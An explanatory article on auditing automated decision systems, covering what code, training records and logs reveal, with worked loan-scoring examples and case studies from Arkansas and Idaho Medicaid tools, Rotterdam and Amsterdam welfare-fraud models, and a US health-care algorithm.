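# Auditing algorithmic decisions from code, training records and logs, and the limits for systems that keep learning

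## What an auditor can inspect, and how models change

Algorithmic auditing means examining how an automated decision system reaches its results and whether those results meet a standard, such as a law against discrimination. Banks use these systems to score loan applicants, employers use them to rank job candidates, and courts use them to estimate which defendants will fail to appear for trial. The auditor may work inside the company, for an outside firm, for a newspaper or university, or for a regulator with the legal power to demand files. Diakopoulos (2026) cautions in *Auditing AI Behavior* that an audit only produces information, and someone else must act on it.

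An auditor's access largely determines what they can find out. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum's *Auditing algorithms* (2022), a discussion paper by the UK's competition, financial, data protection and communications regulators, sorts audits by depth. A governance audit checks policies and paperwork. An empirical audit measures a system's effects from its inputs and outputs, which can expose a problem but generally not its cause. A technical audit examines the data, source code and method.

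### One loan application

Suppose a woman applies online for a loan. She earns $40,000 a year, her existing debts take up 35% of her income, and she has one missed payment on her record. The lender and the figures are invented, and real systems use many more inputs.

The lender built its scoring system from its own files on past borrowers. Each row holds what the lender knew about one borrower at the time of application, and whether that borrower later defaulted. These rows are the training data. A program, the training procedure, went through them and worked out how strongly each fact went together with default. Its product is the deployed model, the learned rule that scores new cases:

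z = −2.5 − 0.02 × (income in thousands) + 4 × (debt share) + 0.6 × (missed payments)

probability of default = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The four numbers −2.5, −0.02, 4 and 0.6 are the model's parameters. For this applicant, z is −2.5 − 0.8 + 1.4 + 0.6 = −1.3, which gives her a score, or probability of default, of about 21%. The lender's policy is to refuse anyone who scores above 20%, so the system recommends refusal. A loan officer then reads her covering letter, finds that the missed payment was the bank's own mistake, and approves the loan.

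An auditor who arrives a year later could ask for seven things:

- the code of the training procedure and of the scoring software
- the training data
- the parameters
- the logged input, meaning the three facts as the system received them that day
- the score
- the threshold of 20%
- the officer's decision and the reason for it

An auditor can easily overlook the threshold because it is outside the model. If a manager had set it at 25%, the system would have recommended approval with the same model parameters. The auditor also needs a record of the officer's decision to explain why the bank paid out a loan that the system recommended refusing. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum uses the term "decision architecture" for the whole process around a model, including human review, and says that regulators care about all of it.

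Few auditors get access to the full list. Diakopoulos distinguishes black-box access, in which the auditor can only submit cases and observe the results, from white-box access to parameters, training procedures and source code. He calls access to the model's surroundings, such as its training data, "outside-the-box". Under Article 74 of the European Union's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must give market surveillance authorities full access to documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, where the authorities need it for their tasks. Source code is better protected, since an authority must make a reasoned request for it and meet two conditions, one of which is that it needs the code to assess whether the system conforms to the Act.

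### The training procedure and the deployed model

In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) distinguish the "trainer" from the "screener", though people often call both "the algorithm". In the loan example, the trainer is the training procedure, which produces the model before the applicant turns up. The screener is the deployed model, which produces a score each time someone applies.

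The distinction matters to an auditor because people make their most important choices in training, when they decide which past cases to include, which outcome to predict and which inputs to offer. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a police department that wants to hire good officers. Some officers are good at making arrests and others at building rapport with the community. If the designers choose arrests as the outcome, the model will give high ranks to applicants who are likely to make arrests, and the department will gradually fill with them. The lender made a similar choice when it predicted default instead of late payment. If it had chosen late payment, the same program would have drawn different parameters from the same files and refused different people. An auditor who had only the finished formula could not tell that the lender had this choice.

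Once people have settled these matters, the data determine the weights. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore describe the model as the mechanical result of the choices in the training procedure. They make an exception for a builder who departs from the standard procedure, for example by adding a penalty for women by hand.

The distinction also matters for the EU's special protection for source code. As Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) point out in *Accountable Algorithms*, the code of a machine learning system shows the method of learning but not the rule that the system learned. In the loan example, an auditor with only the code would know how the lender fits its formula but not that a missed payment adds 0.6. For a learned model, the training data and the parameters may therefore be more valuable to an auditor than the code.

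Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that discrimination should be easier to prove when an algorithm is involved than when people decide alone, which they expect readers to find jarring. If the loan officer had refused the applicant without any model, a court would want to know what rule the officer followed, and why. The officer might lie, or might not know, since a good deal of psychological research suggests that people make up reasons for their choices after the fact. Asking what the officer would have done with a male applicant wouldn't help much either, because the answer would be a guess.

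An auditor who has the model can get exact answers to such questions. Without the missed payment, z falls to −1.9, the score falls to 13%, and the recommendation changes to approval. The auditor can also inspect the choices behind the model. The outcome, the candidate inputs and the training sample are each what Kleinberg and colleagues call "a tangible object", which a firm can store in the ordinary course of business and hand over on request.

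The claim compares algorithms with human decision-makers, so an algorithm can pass the test and still be hard to understand. The claim also concerns only how easily discrimination can be proved, and a model that learns from biased records will still reproduce the bias. Kleinberg and colleagues argue from what good records would make possible and do not report the results of actual audits. They say that without safeguards, above all a duty to store the components, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now.

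Kleinberg and colleagues limit their framework to situations in which the training procedure, the deployed model and the training data are "all fixed, stored objects that can be inspected". Being fixed and being stored are separate requirements, and a lender may meet only one of them. If it deletes the old parameters whenever it installs a new model, each model was fixed while in use, but the one that scored last year's applicant no longer exists. If it saves a copy every night of a model that changes with every repayment, the copies may not include the version that scored an applicant at noon. Kleinberg and colleagues name web search and online advertising as settings that may fail the condition, because firms there may not store enough to rebuild the system as it was at a given instant.

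Some recent technical work aims to make it possible to prove that these objects have not been changed. *ZK-SR117* (2026) proposes a way to show bank supervisors that a lender's fair-lending figures are genuine. The lender would compute a digital fingerprint for each version of the model, the data and the controls, and combine the fingerprints into a single value for each supervisory period. A supervisor could then detect whether any of them had later been replaced. The lender would still have to keep the files, since nobody can rebuild a model from its fingerprint.

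### Locked models, versions and continuous learning

Whether a lender can meet the condition depends largely on how its model changes, and there are three cases to keep apart.

A locked model's parameters do not change while it is in use. A supermarket camera that estimates whether a customer is old enough to buy alcohol is locked if the supplier trains it once and never updates it. A text on medical devices from RAPS, the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, includes static lookup tables and decision trees among its examples. It adds that a locked model generally returns the same result for the same input. The decision can still differ if the model contains an element of chance or if its user moves the working point, as the lender would by raising its threshold to 25%.

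Versioned updating means replacing one locked model with another at identifiable moments, as when an email provider installs a new spam filter every Monday. The lender would be doing the same if it retrained its model in January on another year of repayments. Suppose the weight on a missed payment then fell from 0.6 to 0.5. The same applicant would score 19.8%, just under the threshold, so the January model would recommend approving the loan that the December model had recommended refusing. Each result is correct for its version, and an auditor who tests the wrong version will conclude that somebody tampered with the decision.

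In continuous learning, the model changes during use, based on the cases it handles, without a separate release for each change. Kroll and colleagues describe a search engine that reverses the order of two links because people who type a certain query click the second more often than the first, so the next person to type that query sees a different page. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in its glossary of digital health terms, likewise distinguishes a locked model from a "continual machine learning model", which has a defined learning process that changes its behaviour. This is awkward for regulators because, as an FDA discussion paper on AI-based medical software explains, a product that keeps learning may, after release, give a different output for a set of inputs from the one the agency originally cleared.

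The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum notes that firms update some models weekly or even daily. Even daily updates are versioned if each new model has a number and a release date. A model is learning continuously if a background job rewrites its parameters every few minutes without any release. Learning in use can also increase the number of models to inspect. The Forum mentions models that retrain on a user's own device with local data, so two people who installed the same product end up with models that behave differently.

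### Three questions for an audit

An auditor who has all seven objects from the loan file must still decide which questions to use them to answer: whether the lender applied its stated rule, whether that rule is lawful, and whether it will stay lawful. Evidence that answers one of these questions may not answer the others, and much of the confusion about audits comes from treating an answer to one as an answer to another.

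Kroll and colleagues have a name for what the auditor is checking when asking whether the lender applied its stated rule. They call it procedural regularity: the decider made its decisions under an announced set of rules and applied them consistently in each case. They trace the idea to the American constitutional principle of due process, which requires rules to be general and not designed for one person, and they break it down into four assurances:

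- The decider used the same rule for every decision.
- The decider fixed the whole rule, and reliably recorded it, before knowing who the particular subjects would be.
- Anyone who has the rule and the inputs can reproduce the decision.
- If the decision depends on chance, no interested party controls the random choice.

The lender could fail on any of these. It might quietly use a threshold of 15% for one postcode, or settle on 20% only after seeing that a disliked applicant had scored 21%. It might lose the logged input, so nobody could recompute the score. Or, if it picks some refused applications at random for a second look, a clerk could rerun the draw until a friend's name came up. The officer's approval is regular if the lender's stated rule lets officers correct the bank's own errors, and irregular if the stated rule is that the score decides.

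Kroll and colleagues note that procedural regularity does not make a rule a good one. A lender that announced a surcharge on women's risk scores and applied it to every woman would satisfy all four assurances. The same limit applies to newer methods that check regularity without exposing the model. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) describes a financial institution that wants to keep its credit-risk model secret. The auditor receives a cryptographic proof that the declared model produced the score from approved input data, but never sees the model's parameters. A finding of "compliant" means only that the declared model did the computing, not that the institution should have been allowed to declare that model.

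Kroll and colleagues put regularity first. An auditor who cannot establish that a particular rule produced a decision has little reason to test the rule's properties.

Kleinberg and colleagues describe two long-standing concerns of American discrimination law. Disparate treatment means treating people worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact occurs when a rule that is neutral on its face burdens one group more heavily without sufficient justification. The lender's formula contains neither race nor sex, but it may still be unlawful because an input that correlates with race can act as a stand-in. The auditor can run the model over all of last year's applicants and compare refusal rates between groups. Any gap would still need explaining, since it could come from the outcome the lender chose to predict, the inputs it collected, the borrowers in its files,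 or differences in people's circumstances that the lender did not create. Kleinberg and colleagues regard identifying these sources as the central problem, and the training record makes this feasible.

Records describe a system's past behavior, so they can't establish that a lawful rule will stay lawful. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum observes that an audit generally reports on a system at one point in time, and that earlier performance figures may not hold after retraining. It suggests that audit certificates may need an expiry date. A locked model is the easiest case, but it still carries risk because the lender can change the threshold and the applicant population can drift away from the borrowers in the training data. If the model is updated in versions, the auditor can repeat the tests at each release. A continuously learning model has no such obvious point for retesting, and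 Kroll and colleagues warn that if a system updates its rule after every query, any disclosure of the rule is out of date as soon as the operator makes it.

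## Reading the code

Code review works best when people have written the decision rule by hand, because the program then contains the whole rule. Take an invented state that pays for carers to help disabled people at home. Its regulation lists five daily tasks: eating, dressing, bathing, toileting and moving around. Anyone aged 65 or over who needs help with at least two of them gets 30 hours a week, and anyone else who needs help with at least one gets 15. A programmer turns the regulation into four lines, in which each task counts as 1 if the person needs help with it and 0 otherwise:

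```
tasks = eating + dressing + toileting + moving
if age > 65 and tasks >= 2:   hours = 30
otherwise, if tasks >= 1:     hours = 15
otherwise:                    hours = 0
```

A reviewer starts by tracing each answer on the assessment form to the place where the program uses it. The form has a question about bathing, but the first line doesn't use the answer. The reviewer then compares each branch with the matching part of the regulation. The regulation gives the higher allowance from age 65, but the second line gives it only to people over 65.

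In one test case, these mistakes cause the program to give a 70-year-old woman who needs help with dressing and bathing 15 hours instead of the 30 she should get. In another, a man who needs help only with bathing gets nothing.

Reading the code also helps the reviewer choose which cases to test. As Kroll and colleagues explain, if the code treats a class of inputs alike, one test can cover the whole class. In this program, age matters only around 65, so the reviewer doesn't need to test both a 30-year-old and a 40-year-old. Someone testing without seeing the code might try hundreds of applicants without including one who is exactly 65.

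### Home-care hours in Arkansas

In 2016 the Arkansas Department of Human Services replaced nurses' judgement with an algorithm for setting hours of home care in ARChoices, part of the Medicaid health programme for people on low incomes. About 8,800 people were in ARChoices, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018). The algorithm used about 60 of the answers from an assessment to sort each person into a category with a set number of hours. For some people, scoring three instead of four on a single item meant losing dozens of hours a month. The plaintiffs in one lawsuit alleged an average cut of 43%, according to Justia's summary of a ruling in the case, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*.

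Legal Aid of Arkansas, which represents people who cannot afford a lawyer, learned how the algorithm worked by suing the state. It brought a federal case in 2016 and a state case on behalf of seven people in January 2017. When it announced the state case, it accused the department of hiding a "secret computer algorithm" from public scrutiny (Legal Aid of Arkansas, 2017).

The main error came to light at a hearing in the federal case, when Legal Aid's lawyer asked a designer of the assessment tool whether he could work out the right category from a person's answers. The designer went over one plaintiff's answers. After a break, the state's lawyer told the court that the software had used the wrong calculation and that the state would restore the plaintiff's hours.

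The vendor had installed a version of the algorithm that did not account for diabetes problems, and had also miscoded cerebral palsy. The Markup (2020) reported that these faults reduced hundreds of people's hours. The designer later estimated that the diabetes omission had harmed about 19% of beneficiaries, but he did not accept that it was an error, since New York used the same version.

His objection shows why a reviewer needs to know which program the state meant to run. A reviewer could find the cerebral palsy fault by comparing the code with its specification. The diabetes version may have matched its specification, and the mistake was installing it in Arkansas. Someone who read only the version Arkansas was supposed to use would have found nothing wrong.

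In May 2018 state judge Wendell Griffen barred the department from using the algorithm until it had properly adopted a rule, because it had not given adequate notice of the change. A federal Medicaid official told the state that the government would not approve a return to the nurses' judgement because that method was too subjective, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. The state then adopted a new rule, and the court lifted its injunction, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019).

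The replacement was simpler but still relied on algorithms. According to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, by the advocacy group TechTonic Justice, the new system classed 30% of the people in the programme as ineligible for any care, and many lost their care before they could appeal. Three people who sued over their treatment in the programme received a $460,000 settlement, including legal costs, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Three disabled Arkansans obtain historic settlement and program improvements* (2023).

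### Care budgets in Idaho

Idaho's Medicaid programme sets a yearly care budget for each adult with a developmental disability. When many budgets suddenly fell by 20 or 30%, the Idaho branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked how the state had calculated them. The state replied that the formula was a trade secret. The ACLU sued in January 2012, and within a couple of weeks the judge ordered the state to disclose the formula, according to Stanley's (2017) *Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence Decisionmaking Highlighted In Idaho ACLU Case*. The ACLU then spent roughly $50,000 on experts to examine the formula and the data behind it.

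The arithmetic was easy to follow. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes one woman's calculation, which began with a constant of $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, for a running total of $30,167.94. Further additions and subtractions produced her budget.

Anyone with the spreadsheet could check that sum. The spreadsheet did not explain why her age should cost her $3,190.68. The state had built the tool from past records, so the experts had to look at those too. It started with 3,512 records and threw out about 1,300 as plainly wrong. Many others had identity numbers that matched nothing in the state's systems, or missing or unbelievable entries, including a budget of $24 million for one person. In the end the statistical software could use only 733 records, about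 a fifth of the original number. (The court says that 66% went unused, apparently counting from the records left after the first cut.)

The state argued that the remaining sample was still statistically significant. The judge replied that so many known errors suggested further unknown ones and poor quality control. The state's staff estimated that the tool gave inadequate budgets to as many as 10 or 15% of participants. When staff still reviewed the tool's figures by hand, 62% of budgets went up on review, but the state had abolished that step. It had never checked how many people were getting too little. A manager testified that the state had meant to test the tool regularly but had received legal advice to stop during the lawsuit.

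In March 2016 the judge ruled that the tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits, in violation of due process. He ordered the state to work with the plaintiffs' lawyers on a plan to improve the tool and test it regularly. Three months later, the *Partial Declaratory Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, 2016) gave any person the right to inspect and copy the budget formulas, the software and the data behind them, with personal details removed.

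That judgment did not cover a copyrighted questionnaire whose scores fed into the budget. Assessors copied its scores by hand from page to page and added them up, and the District Court noted that a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Participants could look at their answers but not copy them or use them at an appeal hearing. The judge found that this, too, violated due process. Reading all of the budget software's code would not have revealed that an assessor had added up a column wrongly.

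Finding the faults proved much quicker than replacing the tool. The parties settled in 2016, but Idaho has still not put a fair new system in place, according to the ACLU of Idaho's page on the case, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, last updated in November 2025. The court appointed a special master in 2024 to speed up the work.

### Why careful readers miss things

The Arkansas algorithm fits on about 20 printed pages. Most software is far longer, and experts can miss a mistake even in a short section of code. Kroll and colleagues cite Heartbleed, a common programming error that created a security risk for most internet users. The code was public and had passed a review, but nobody noticed the error for two years. Commercial tools for catching such errors also missed it, because its structure differed slightly from what they were designed to detect.

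A program's behaviour depends partly on things outside its code, which a reviewer also needs to know to predict the result of a particular run. Many programs that draw random samples use the time of day as a starting value, so nobody can reproduce the sample without knowing when the program ran. Programs also use code from shared libraries, and a new version of a library can change what an unchanged line of the program does.

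Programmers can also deliberately hide what their code does. Kroll and colleagues mention an annual contest in which entrants write code that looks harmless to other programmers but does something wrong, such as miscounting votes. Hidden entry points in commercial security products have gone unnoticed for years despite expert review. Theoretical work shows that some hidden behaviour can escape inspection altogether.

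### What no checking program can do

Better tools will catch more of these mistakes, but there is a mathematical limit to what they can do. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually finish or run forever. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code. The program would then run forever if the checker predicted that it would finish, and stop if the checker predicted that it would run forever, so the checker would be wrong either way.

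Rice's theorem, a related result, shows that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property. The only exceptions are trivial properties, which either every program has or none has.

No auditing tool can tell, for every decision program, whether it would ever refuse anyone. An auditor could take any program and build a new one that runs it, ignores its result and then refuses the applicant. The new program refuses someone exactly when the original finishes, so a tool that always answered the auditor's question would also reveal whether any given program finishes, which Turing proved impossible.

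The theorem still allows an auditor to answer the question for one particular program. The home-care program at the start of this section takes an age and five yes-or-no answers. With ages from 0 to 120, there are 121 × 32 = 3,872 possible combinations. A computer can run all of them almost instantly, which would show what the program does in every case.

Larger programs have too many possible inputs for this, but programmers can still prove invariants, which are facts about a program that hold for every input. A lender's programmers could write the scoring software so that it cannot read the applicant's sex, and a reviewer could then prove that this field never affects the score, though other inputs could still act as stand-ins for sex. Kroll and colleagues report that the aviation industry uses methods of this kind to ensure that guidance software never crashes. Some programming languages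 rule out the mistake behind Heartbleed.

Kroll and colleagues conclude that an observer can be certain of a property only if the builders designed the program to guarantee it. In a later paper, *The fallacy of inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) goes further and argues that engineers can design systems to avoid the mathematical limits, so a system that nobody can examine reflects a choice by the people who control it. This argument is persuasive for software that a government has yet to order, since the government can make such guarantees a condition of purchase. It is less useful to an auditor who has to examine a finished system.

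### When the rule comes from data

The reviewer of the home-care program noticed the missing task because the regulation and the code both dealt with tasks one by one. A learned model gives a reviewer much less to compare. Idaho built its tool from data too, but it was an easy case because the result was a list of dollar amounts in a spreadsheet. A large neural network may have many millions of parameters, and usually none of them stands for a single fact such as needing help with bathing.

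Most of those parameters are not in the source code, so Kroll and colleagues consider machine learning particularly ill-suited to code review. Two lenders could use identical code to train models on different borrowers' files and end up refusing different people.

X, formerly Twitter, has twice published code from its recommendation system, and the releases show that what outsiders can learn depends heavily on what a company withholds. In 2023 it withheld its models' parameters and training data, but readers could still see how the system combined its predictions. A model estimated how likely a user was to like, reply to or report a post, and the program multiplied each estimate by a weight and added up the results. People had chosen these weights, and the company published them. The weight for a reply was much larger than the weight for a like, and the weight for a report was large and negative.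 Outsiders could not work out which posts a given user would see, because the estimates depended on the withheld parameters.

The code that X released in January 2026 was for a newer system built around a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots. X said it had removed every hand-designed input and most of the hand-written rules. The code again listed the actions that the model predicts and showed that the program combines the predictions in a weighted sum, but X left out the values of the weights. Readers could tell that replies and reports affected the ranking, but not by how much. The newer system also relied more on its learned model, so readers could learn less about its behaviour from the code.

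A regulator can learn three things from a learned system's source code. The first is what the model is trying to optimise. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* (2021), a study of how regulators could audit social media platforms, recommends code audits for this purpose. The second is whether the program reads an input it should not, such as an applicant's race. The third is whether it contains hand-written adjustments, such as a penalty for women added after the model has produced its score. Such an adjustment might not appear in the training data or the parameters.

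Kroll adds that reviewers can read design documents and software tests, which record what the builders meant the system to do. For a learned model, code review can catch some kinds of wrongdoing, but a reviewer who finds none still doesn't know how the model treats people.

The amount of code is another obstacle. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that individual engineers at large companies rarely understand how every part of their platform works. In the litigation over the US law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app, the source code reportedly came to about two billion lines, and a review was expected to take three years. That is about 1.8 million lines a day, so automated tools would have to do nearly all the reading. The company's engineers would also keep changing the code during the review.

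### When an EU authority can demand the code

Under Article 74(13) of the EU's AI Act, a market surveillance authority that wants a high-risk system's source code must make a reasoned request and show that it needs the code to assess conformity. It must also have exhausted the tests and checks it can carry out with the provider's data and documentation, or have found them insufficient.

This order makes sense for a learned model, whose code is rarely the most informative record. It also means companies don't have to hand over valuable code when a simpler check would do. But an authority looking for a hand-written adjustment may have to spend months on tests before it can open the file that contains it.

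Reading the code first would be quicker for rules written entirely by people. But the Act's recitals exclude systems that only carry out such rules from its definition of AI, so an authority that wanted to inspect a program like the four-line home-care rule would probably have to rely on another law.

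## Recording how the model was trained

The code of a learned system doesn't contain the rule it learned, so an auditor also needs a record of which outcome its builders chose to predict, which inputs they used, which cases they included and which training procedure they followed.

A firm may leave gaps in its records without meaning to hide anything. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) uses the term "unwitting opacity" for cases in which the people who build or run a system don't think to record how their organisation made decisions about it. The paper adds that an auditor can also receive too much information. Ten thousand files from a lender are of little use to an auditor if the lender doesn't say which ones it used for training.

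### The outcome to predict

The firm should record which outcome the model predicts, how the firm measured that outcome, which other outcomes it had data for, and why it rejected them.

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems use to pick patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. They had its inputs, its scores and the outcome it predicted for patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Of these patients, 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

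The researchers compared the scores with the patients' medical records. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. The algorithm did not use race. Its purpose was to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but its developers had trained it to predict the next year's medical costs. It predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, the next year's costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients.

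The health system spent $1,801 less per year on Black patients than on other patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, lower trust in doctors and discrimination. An accurate forecast of spending therefore understated how much care Black patients needed, and an auditor who tested the algorithm only against actual spending would have found little wrong.

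To measure the disparity, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the threshold were equally sick. In the simulation, the share of Black patients among those selected automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%, a figure no working model achieved. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained three models that differed only in the outcome each was trained to predict, using two-thirds of the data for training and the rest for testing. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

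| Outcome predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among those selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The main analysis covers one hospital, but the algorithm's manufacturer repeated it on about 3.7 million patients nationally and confirmed the result. The manufacturer and the researchers then trained the model to predict a combination of cost and health, using the same sample and inputs. Black patients were still sicker than White patients with the same score, but the gap was 84% smaller.

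Kleinberg and colleagues want plaintiffs to be able to ask how large the disparity would have been if the firm had trained its model to predict a different outcome from its files. They also suggest checking the firm's stated reasons against its conduct. For example, an employer may claim that it predicts punctuality because it values punctuality most, but years of performance reviews and promotions may contradict this. Outcomes that are themselves human judgements deserve particular suspicion, because a model that predicts whom managers would have hired will also learn the managers' prejudices.

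### The inputs

The list of inputs should include everything the builders gave the model, even inputs the trained model does not use, along with where each input came from and what its values mean.

From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a model to rank welfare recipients by their risk of fraud, and each year investigated about 1,000 of those with the highest scores. Lighthouse Reports (2023), an investigative journalism organisation, spent two years trying to obtain the code, model and training data of such a system. Rotterdam eventually provided the code and the model but refused to release the training data, and sent charts of each input instead. The journalists found the rows of training data, without names or addresses, in the code of the web page that displayed the charts. The city confirmed that it had disclosed the data by accident.

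The model used 315 inputs. Some were caseworkers' subjective assessments, including comments on people's appearance, and about 20 concerned language. To test the effect of language, Lighthouse Reports made two copies of the data, identical except that everybody had poor Dutch in one and good Dutch in the other. The model was about 2.2 times as likely to flag people in the copy with poor Dutch. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has found that selecting people as high-risk because of their language is indirect discrimination by origin. Rotterdam later accepted that the Dutch-language inputs were an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background.

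One input was a numerical code for the language a person spoke. The city admitted that it didn't know what the code 0 meant, though many people had it and the model flagged a disproportionate number of them.

A firm can also cause a disparity by collecting too little data. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine an employer that records which high school each applicant attended but not how well they did there. Its model can't identify a strong student from a poor school, so it ranks fewer minority applicants highly. An auditor can look for such omissions by comparing the list of data the firm collects with what other firms in the industry collect.

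Removing race from the list of inputs doesn't necessarily help. Kleinberg and colleagues simulated college admissions using data on a national sample of American students, and kept the share of admitted students with low college grades at 14%. A model without race as an input admitted a class that was 7% Black. When race was included, the figure rose to 19%, because school results predicted college grades differently for Black and White students. Courts might well forbid the model that used race, but an auditor who only checked the list for forbidden inputs would miss the effect of leaving race out.

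### The cases in the sample

An auditor needs to know how each case got into the sample, which cases the builders removed, whether they gave some cases more weight than others, and which cases they set aside for testing. Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires datasets for high-risk systems to be relevant, representative and, to the extent possible, free of errors and complete, according to the summary in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025).

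Rotterdam's training data fell well short of that. People under 27 made up about 7% of welfare recipients, so a representative sample of the same size would have included about 880 of them, but the training data had only 52. Yet age was the most important input, and the model had learned from those few cases to give young people higher scores.

About half of the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with about 21% of those the city had checked at random. The city counted honest mistakes as well as deliberate fraud. The training data combined the random checks with investigations prompted by anonymous tips, and with campaigns against particular groups, such as all young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. Lighthouse Reports explains that if tips uncover more fraud than campaigns do, and more of the tips concern women, the model will associate women with fraud even if men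 commit just as much.

The journalists couldn't determine whether this had happened because they didn't know which people the city had picked at random. They also lacked the fraud labels, which recorded the result of each past investigation. They could show that the model flagged some groups more often, but not whether it was wrong about them more often. Releasing those two columns would have let them test much more.

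The Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the city's abandoned attempt to build a fairer model for deciding which welfare applications needed investigation. The model used 15 inputs, none of which stated an applicant's sex or ethnicity, but Lighthouse Reports found that its training sample still came from past investigations. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", although caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the city's beneficiaries. The city admitted that the label depended on subjective judgement.

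In a trial without consequences for applicants, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city then reweighted the training cases. Among applications worth investigating, it gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western ones, and it did the reverse among the rest. This removed most of the gap. But when the city used the new model on real applications for three months in 2023, it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. The city shelved the project that November.

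Lighthouse Reports could not explain why the bias reversed. But the case shows why an auditor needs the weights as well as the data, because the city changed the model's behaviour considerably without adding or deleting any rows.

Auditing the Amsterdam model took journalists eight months, even though the city cooperated. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual applications, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and sent back totals, which the journalists had to trust. The city also failed to reproduce its own split of the data into training and test cases, and some repeated results differed from the published ones by more than rounding error.

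### The training procedure and the retraining test

A model can discriminate even if the firm chose a sensible outcome, good inputs and a fair sample, because somebody tampered with the training or did it badly. The record should therefore include the training program, its settings, the versions of the software it used, and anything done to the model after training.

To check the training, Kleinberg and colleagues propose that the auditor train a new model from the firm's recorded outcome, inputs and cases, then compare it with the firm's model on cases that neither has seen. Standard training should find the most accurate formula that the data allow, so if the auditor's model predicts much better, the firm's training did something other than maximize accuracy.

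Suppose the lender has set aside 10,000 past borrowers for testing, of whom 1,000 defaulted. Each model picks the 1,000 borrowers it scores as riskiest. All the figures are invented.

| | Lender's model | Auditor's model |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulters among the 1,000 picked | 420 | 510 |
| Women among the 1,000 picked | 600 | 480 |
| Defaulters among those women | 190 | 245 |

The auditor should first rule out luck. Suppose both models caught the same 350 defaulters, the lender's model alone caught another 70, and the auditor's model alone caught another 160. If the models were equally good, those 230 borrowers would divide roughly evenly, and the difference between the two groups would rarely exceed 30 (about twice the square root of 230), but here it is 90.

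The lender's model also picked more women than the auditor's, and fewer of the women it picked defaulted. A hidden penalty for women would produce this pattern, but so would a careless program that misread blank fields, if women's files contained more of them. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that a firm may just have put too little work into its engineering, so the test can justify further investigation but can't prove intent.

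The auditor can then run the lender's own program on the recorded data. If this produces a model much like the auditor's, somebody probably changed the deployed model after training, or the record is wrong. If it reproduces the poor model, the fault is in the program or its settings. Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest training on simulated data. The auditor could invent borrowers among whom women default less often than men, and run the lender's program on their data. If the model still rated women as riskier, the auditor would need to read the program very closely.

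Some gaps have legitimate explanations. An auditor using methods from 2026 may easily beat a model from 2019, so a fair comparison uses methods available to the firm at the time. A firm may also give up some accuracy for a model that people can understand, as Amsterdam was willing to do when it chose a type of model because it was easier to explain. That explanation is much more convincing if the firm wrote it down before anyone complained.

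The test also depends on the lender having kept the 10,000 test borrowers out of the training data. If the lender trained the model on them, the test will overstate how well the model performs. An auditor who can't reconstruct which records were used for training and which for testing, as Amsterdam couldn't, can't reliably make the comparison.

### When the retraining test finds nothing

The auditor starts from the firm's choices and therefore repeats any mistakes in them. The health algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied would probably have passed the retraining test, because it predicted costs well and any auditor working from the same record would also have predicted costs.

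A firm can also discriminate by choosing among equally accurate models. Suppose the lender trains two models, and for each one, 510 of the 1,000 borrowers it ranks as riskiest default. One relies more on missed payments and the other on debt. The two groups of 1,000 have 800 borrowers in common, so each model ranks 200 people as high-risk whom the other does not. The woman in the opening example might score 21% under the first model and 17% under the second. Only the first would recommend refusing her, and the lender would have no reason based on accuracy to prefer it.

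The same can happen to whole groups. A lender that wanted to refuse women could train 200 models, discard the less accurate ones, and keep whichever of the rest refused the most women. An auditor's model would be no more accurate, so the retraining test would find no gap.

This weakens the claim by Kleinberg and colleagues that the model follows mechanically from the choices made in training. The claim holds only if those choices include the decision about which finished model to keep and details that firms may consider too trivial to record, such as the random numbers the program started from. A firm should therefore record every model it seriously considered, with its accuracy, its results for each group, and the reason for accepting or rejecting it.

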